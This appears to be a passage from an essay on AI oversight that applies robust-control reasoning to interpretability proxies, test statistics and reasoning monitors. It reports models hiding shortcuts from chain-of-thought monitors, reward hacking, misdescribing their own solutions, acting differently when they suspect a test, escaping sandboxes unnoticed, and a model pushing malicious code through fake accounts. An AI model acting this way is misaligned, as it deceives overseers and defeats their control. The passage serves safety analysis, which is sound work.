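Li's *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) tested whether attribution graphs predict what happens when a researcher changes a feature. The main tests used autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features, such as the 16 with the highest scores out of 32,768. The language models were small, with 70 or 160 million parameters.

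Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the 3.0 to 2.8, the feature that scores 2.9 replaces it. One feature then falls from 3.0 to zero, and the other rises from zero to 2.9. A standard attribution graph holds the selection fixed, so it predicts only that the first of these features falls by 0.2.

Across five pairs of public autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair, the standard graph's median error was 74% of the size of the true change. A corrected graph, which selects the features again after the predicted change, reduced the error to 12%. Reducing a feature by 10%, rather than setting it to zero, changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases.

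However, when Li wrote the corrected graph's predicted features back into the language model, they predicted the intervention's effect on its choice between singular and plural verbs less accurately than the uncorrected graph's did. The features that entered and left the selection produced a larger change than the model itself makes, so at least part of each jump comes from the autoencoder's selection rule. The test covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders, but it shows that improving a description of the proxy can make it less accurate about the model.

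### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs require more of an explanation, because it must help prove how well the original model performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible sequences.

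The models attend far more strongly to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The proofs use this explanation to avoid running the models on every sequence. For example, to cover (7, 12, 60, 33), one proof checks simpler sequences such as (7, 7, 60, 33) and (12, 60, 12, 33), which keep the largest and the last number. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original.

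The proof uses the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out. The result is therefore a true lower bound on accuracy however wrong the explanation is, though a poor explanation gives a weaker bound.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Cost grows with number of values, v, roughly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | v⁵ |
| Check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | v³ |
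| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | v² |

Checking the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a tension between an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. The saving from checking the simpler sequences grows with sequence length. Adding a fifth number would multiply the computation needed to run every sequence by about 80, but the computation needed to check the simpler ones by only about 1.6.

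These proofs guarantee a minimum average accuracy over equally likely sequences, but they don't limit the worst error. A guarantee of 95.3% still allows mistakes on almost 800,000 sequences. To exclude a particular failure, a researcher would have to define it precisely and prove that it never happens.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is that small unexplained errors accumulate. If a model has 100 errors of size 0.1 with random signs, their sum is typically around 1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. That might make proofs about larger models feasible,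 but it would give up the protection against an adversary that a worst-case bound provides.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to derive such proofs automatically from a crosscoder instead of by hand for each model. The error bound after each layer is the previous bound times the layer's Lipschitz constant, plus the error the layer adds. If every layer has a constant of 2 and adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.7 after three layers and 102 after ten. For the small story-writing model, the method gives informative bounds within a single MLP but not for the whole network.

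Another approach is to certify an explanation only near the input that produced it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for mechanisms inside pretrained transformers, and its certificates distinguish between published findings that look equally convincing on single inputs. Robust control similarly certifies a controller over an uncertainty set. But a certificate that a known mechanism persists near one input does not rule out an unknown mechanism elsewhere.

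### When no dangerous mechanism appears

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that an overseer who finds nothing that looks like deception in a replacement of her model should not conclude that the model itself has no deception. Two networks can give the same output by different internal methods, so the model may contain a mechanism that the replacement lacks. The survey calls this the proxy fidelity problem.

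The methods described above can miss a mechanism in several ways. The mechanism may lie in the error terms, as with the scrambled request for malware. It may work through attention, which the local replacement model records but does not explain. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that it copies the letter B from the right option, but not how it recognised that option as right. Some behaviour depends on a feature being inactive because others suppress it, and attribution graphs normally show only active features. Finally, a mechanism that none of the tested prompts triggers will not appear in any graph.

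A positive finding is easier to check than a negative one because it gives researchers a specific feature to test. If the replacement model contains a feature that seems to cause deception, researchers can change that feature in the original model and see whether the behaviour changes.

Failing to find a mechanism in a model is stronger evidence that it is absent when the search method detects more of the mechanisms that exist. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model contains one. If her method finds 60% of such mechanisms and never raises a false alarm, a negative result lowers the chance to about 4%. If it finds only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 9%. She could estimate the detection rate by planting known mechanisms in test models and having a separate team search for them. The estimate would be too high if planted mechanisms were easier to find than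 those that arise in ordinary training.

Building several replacement models would help a little. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features, so one may reveal what another misses. But replacements of the same kind, trained on the same data, can share blind spots, as reward models in an ensemble can share a bias.

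A small-gain argument needs a limit on how far the model's computation can depart from the replacement's. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a theorem that derives such a limit from reconstruction error. Average error would not be enough for this theorem, which would probably also need a limit on how differently the model and the replacement respond to interventions. Without such a theorem, the overseer can report that her method found no dangerous mechanism on the prompts she examined, but she should not relax her other safeguards on that basis. If she also trains the model until the replacement looks harmless, the finding loses much of its value, because training may have moved the mechanism to where the replacement does not show it.

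## Monitors and tests that the overseen model can respond to

An overseer who relies on a reward model or a replacement network needs to know how wrong it can be. She usually compares it with the AI system on a sample of cases and uses the results to set a bound on the error. Control engineers often test physical systems in the same way, and they have worked out how much such tests can establish if the system behaves the same way during a test as afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for a beam, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

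### What measurements can show about an uncertainty set

Around 1990, the most popular methods for fitting models to data did not supply the error bound that robust control needs, because they attributed every discrepancy between model and plant to random noise. Smith and Doyle (1992) began to address this problem in *Model Validation* by asking whether any plant in a given uncertainty set, with some permitted amount of noise, could have produced the recorded data. If none could, the set is wrong. Poolla and colleagues considered the same question in 1994 for signals recorded at discrete times.

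Suppose a model predicts that the output equals the input, with a relative error of at most w and sensor noise of at most 1. An engineer applies an input of 10 and reads 13. Noise accounts for at most 1 of the difference, so the model is wrong by at least 2, or 20%. The reading rules out w = 0.1 but not w = 0.2. Further readings can raise this lower limit on w but can never prove that 0.2 is enough. The title of the paper's earlier version, Smith and Doyle's *Model Invalidation* (1989), is therefore more accurate. The limit also depends on how much noise the engineer allows. If she allowed noise of up to 3, the same reading would be consistent with a perfect model.

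To get an upper limit on the error, an engineer has to assume something about the cases she did not test, such as the slope bound that Dean and colleagues used for learned vision. She also has to measure the error under the right conditions. The plant that Rohrs and colleagues simulated differed from its model mainly at high frequencies, so slow test signals would not have revealed most of the error. The control theorist Michel Gevers describes validation experiments under conditions that suit the controller the engineer intends to build.

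### What 3,000 clean tests support

An overseer of a language model may give up on bounding the worst error and try to limit how often the model fails. If it fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that n independent tests find no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. If the overseer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failure, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After n tests with no failure, the limit is about 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise it to about 0.16%, and a limit of one in a million would require about three million tests with no failure.

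Unlike model validation, this calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate, because random sampling provides the assumption about untested cases that validation lacks. The tests must be a random sample of the conditions of use. If the overseer's staff invent the 3,000 requests, the limit applies only to the kind of requests they invent. Even with a perfect sample, a limit of 0.1% may not be reassuring, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day could meet it and still fail almost 100,000 times a day.

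The limit also applies only to the model as it behaved during the tests. Later training can change that behaviour, and the model can behave differently when it recognises a test.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use a second model to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An overseer who relies on written reasoning uses the monitor's reading of it as her proxy for what the system is doing.

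*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The run was small, and Google released no model from it. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

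The following figures are per 100 shortcuts at the start and assume that the number of shortcuts grew as fast as the signs of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Silent shortcuts | 11 | 46 |
| Shortcut-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. By the end of training, a given number of these words corresponded to about three times as many shortcuts as at the start. An overseer who relied on the initial ratio would have expected 39 shortcuts when there were 126, an error of more than 200% relative to her estimate. A robust stability test that allows for a relative error of 80%, or even 100%, would not cover an error this large.

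Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts "stayed roughly constant throughout training" (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The penalty therefore probably caused the change, but two small runs are too little evidence to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. OpenAI researchers reported the same effect in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to leave that out and kept cheating.

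The effect does not require the model to intend any deception. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.8 and a shortcut earns 1, and that developers deduct 0.5 when the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A silent shortcut then earns the most, and a larger deduction would not change that. Suppose also that before training, half of the model's attempts are honest, 44% use a shortcut openly and 6% use one silently. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with β = 0.1, gives the result of training:

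| After training | Honest | Open shortcut | Silent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the deduction | 12% | 78% | 11% |
| With the deduction | 52% | 2% | 46% |

In this example, the deduction reduces shortcuts from 88% of attempts to 48%. But the monitor detects them in only 2% of attempts, so the developers could easily conclude that they had solved the problem.

A reward model can be over-optimised even if its errors do not change. But in Google's run, the penalty weakened the connection between the model's written reasoning and its behaviour, so the overseer's action increased the error. This violates the fourth condition for a bounded-error guarantee.

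### Less to read from one model to the next

The gap between what a monitor reads and what a model does can also grow without anyone penalising the model's reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked properties that make misbehaving AI agents easier to catch. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected.

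A monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies partly on the model needing to write that reasoning out. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models in the tests, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they could rarely keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly told the models to leave the content out, so the result does not show how often models do this in ordinary use.

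AISI also ran simulations in which a model tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identified only as DERWENT, a code name, did so in 32%. Mythos 5.2 declined to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

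AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But a monitor's error rate on one model is weak evidence of its error rate on the next. Sometimes no measurement exists even for the current model. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

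### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also covers models that change their behaviour when they suspect that someone is testing or watching them. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

The effect on a statistical bound could be large. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and that it considers this in 96% of tests but never in use. Then only 120 of 3,000 clean tests provide evidence about its behavior in use, and the overseer's upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%. If the model considered this in every test, the tests would give no limit.

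These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. A model may consider the possibility and behave no differently. It may also be just as suspicious in real use, in which case the tests could still be representative. The overseer needs to know how differently the model behaves in tests and in real use, which the 96% figure does not measure.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would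 harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

Newer Claude models behaved better in such replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training would explain the improvement, but so would the models' greater awareness of being tested. An overseer who sees only the test results cannot tell these explanations apart.

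An overseer can vary the cues that suggest a test and observe how the model's behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured the behaviour of agents. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and it reports the effect of one sentence in one environment.

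The post also shows how easily people can mistake a real discrepancy for noise. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of peralice's other tasks that the remaining cases looked like grading software errors, but closer inspection revealed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

One way Anthropic measures test awareness is to have an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript of an automated audit, and another model judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It was judged to have done so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the published results give little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An overseer would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to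 correct her bound.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers use evidence of this kind in formal arguments about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that is present in all situations. The argument depends heavily on the claim about misalignment, because Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

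Anthropic gives four lines of evidence against hidden misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It judges that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". This reasoning is sound if the four are independent. If an overseer starts with even odds, and each line of evidence is three times as likely when there is no hidden misalignment, together they lower its probability to about 1%. But if all four could look reassuring for the same reason, they count as little more than one, which lowers the probability only to about 25%. Test awareness could be a shared reason for some of them, since it could distort both the alignment assessment and some of the experience with earlier models, but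 it would not affect what Anthropic knows about its own training process. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than Anthropic believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

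Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions. METR had much greater access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined a different risk, that of AI systems speeding up AI research. METR also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

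A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities is closer to robust control than one based on its good behaviour, because limited capabilities restrict the harm a model can do whatever its aims. However, developers measure capabilities with tests too, and a model that fails a test may not have tried to pass it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment benchmarks.

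### A hostile error within a known bound

Robust control can still be useful for a model that reacts to its overseer, because the small-gain theorem holds for any error within its bound, even one chosen by an adversary.

In the earlier example, an overseer corrects how readily a model refuses requests. Her test reads x(1 + δ) when the true deviation is x, and she subtracts the whole reading each time. If δ always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, her corrections work even if the model chooses δ to frustrate her. She can also allow for milder reactions in advance. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. If an overseer knew that this reaction could weaken her readings by at most half, she could include it in the uncertainty set.

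But suppose she estimated the 0.5 from tests in which the model behaved unusually well, and δ is −1.2 in use. The reading then has the wrong sign, so a model that refuses too little seems to refuse too much, and each correction makes the deviation 20% larger. The theorem is still correct, but one of its assumptions came from data that the model could influence.

An overseer can measure reactivity, just as an engineer usually uses data to set a bound on a beam. But her experiment gives only a lower limit on the effect, like any attempt to refute an uncertainty set. If a sentence about testing makes a model cheat a fifth as often, multiplying every failure rate from her tests by five, or even ten, might not be enough. Other signs of a test might have a larger effect, and the model might recognise some that she has not thought of. The factor also changes between models. It was less than 1.1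 for Fable 5.1 and almost 5 for the next release, Fable 5.2.

### Limits on what the system can do

An overseer can get a firmer bound from restrictions that work however the model behaves. If an agent can spend at most $100 a day, it cannot spend more than $3,000 in 30 days, even if every test of its honesty was wrong. Hussain and colleagues placed limits on an adaptive controller's parameters for a similar purpose.

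After the July incident, AISI (2026) said that its own tests must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its evaluations. AISI tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reconsidered how it designs them. Only the access restrictions give a bound that does not depend on interpreting the model correctly.

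Restrictions also make a test less informative about what agents could do. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers would have it. The robust stability test imposes a similar trade-off on controllers.

The restrictions can fail too. Mythos 5.2 got out of a weak sandbox unnoticed in 45% of attempts, so an overseer should not assume a barrier is perfect just because its designers believe in it. But she can inspect the barrier, rebuild it or have other people attack it without needing the model to reveal its intentions. A restriction also has to cover indirect effects. A model that can only write text cannot access a bank account directly, but it may persuade someone who can.

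### Tests that the model cannot tell from use

A second way to restore a bound is to make tests look like use. Suppose a model fails in a fraction t of tests and a fraction f of real uses. An observer could use these failures to guess which situation is which, by guessing "use" whenever the model fails. He would guess "use" in a fraction f of real uses and a fraction t of tests, a difference of f − t. If no method available to the model can achieve a difference greater than ε, then

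f ≤ t + ε

This holds even for a hostile model, because any difference between its failure rates in tests and in use would itself distinguish the two. If the tests support a failure rate below 0.1% and ε is 1%, the rate in use is below 1.1%. To support a limit of 0.2%, the overseer would need an ε of at most 0.1%, so the tests would have to imitate use almost perfectly.

She also has to estimate ε. She can train classifiers to separate tests from real use, or ask language models to do it, but the best result gives only a lower bound on ε, because the model under test may detect a difference that these methods miss. The value of ε can also grow as models become more capable, because the same tests may become easier to detect.

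If the overseer picks real uses at random and has people check them afterwards, ε is zero because her sample is drawn from actual use. The calculation with 3,000 clean cases then applies directly, provided the checkers recognise failures. This method finds failures only after they have happened, which is acceptable for rude answers or faulty code but not for a successful attack on a power grid.

### Monitors kept out of training

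The third remedy is to keep the monitor's output out of training, so that training does not directly reward behaviour that makes the monitor less accurate. Dragan and Popa give Google's accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant in the comparison run, which is direct but limited evidence that this remedy helps.

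Even if developers don't train against a monitor's verdict, it can influence which version of a model they release. Suppose they train 20 versions that all take shortcuts equally often but differ in how often they mention them. If they release the version with the fewest alarms, they choose the one whose reasoning reveals least, although they penalized none of them. This pressure is much weaker than in training, because they have only 20 versions to choose from, but it grows if they repeat the process with every release. They could measure the monitor's error with a second monitor whose results play no part in that choice. Once they retrain models until those models also pass the second monitor, its results influence the models too, and they need a third monitor to measure its error.

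An overseer can act on a monitor's output without training the model against the monitor, by blocking a single action or withdrawing the model from use. Neither changes the model's weights, so neither trains it to write differently. But the model can still respond while it runs. OpenAI's agents wrote less when the company told them about the monitor, and an agent that sees its actions blocked can infer that it is being monitored.
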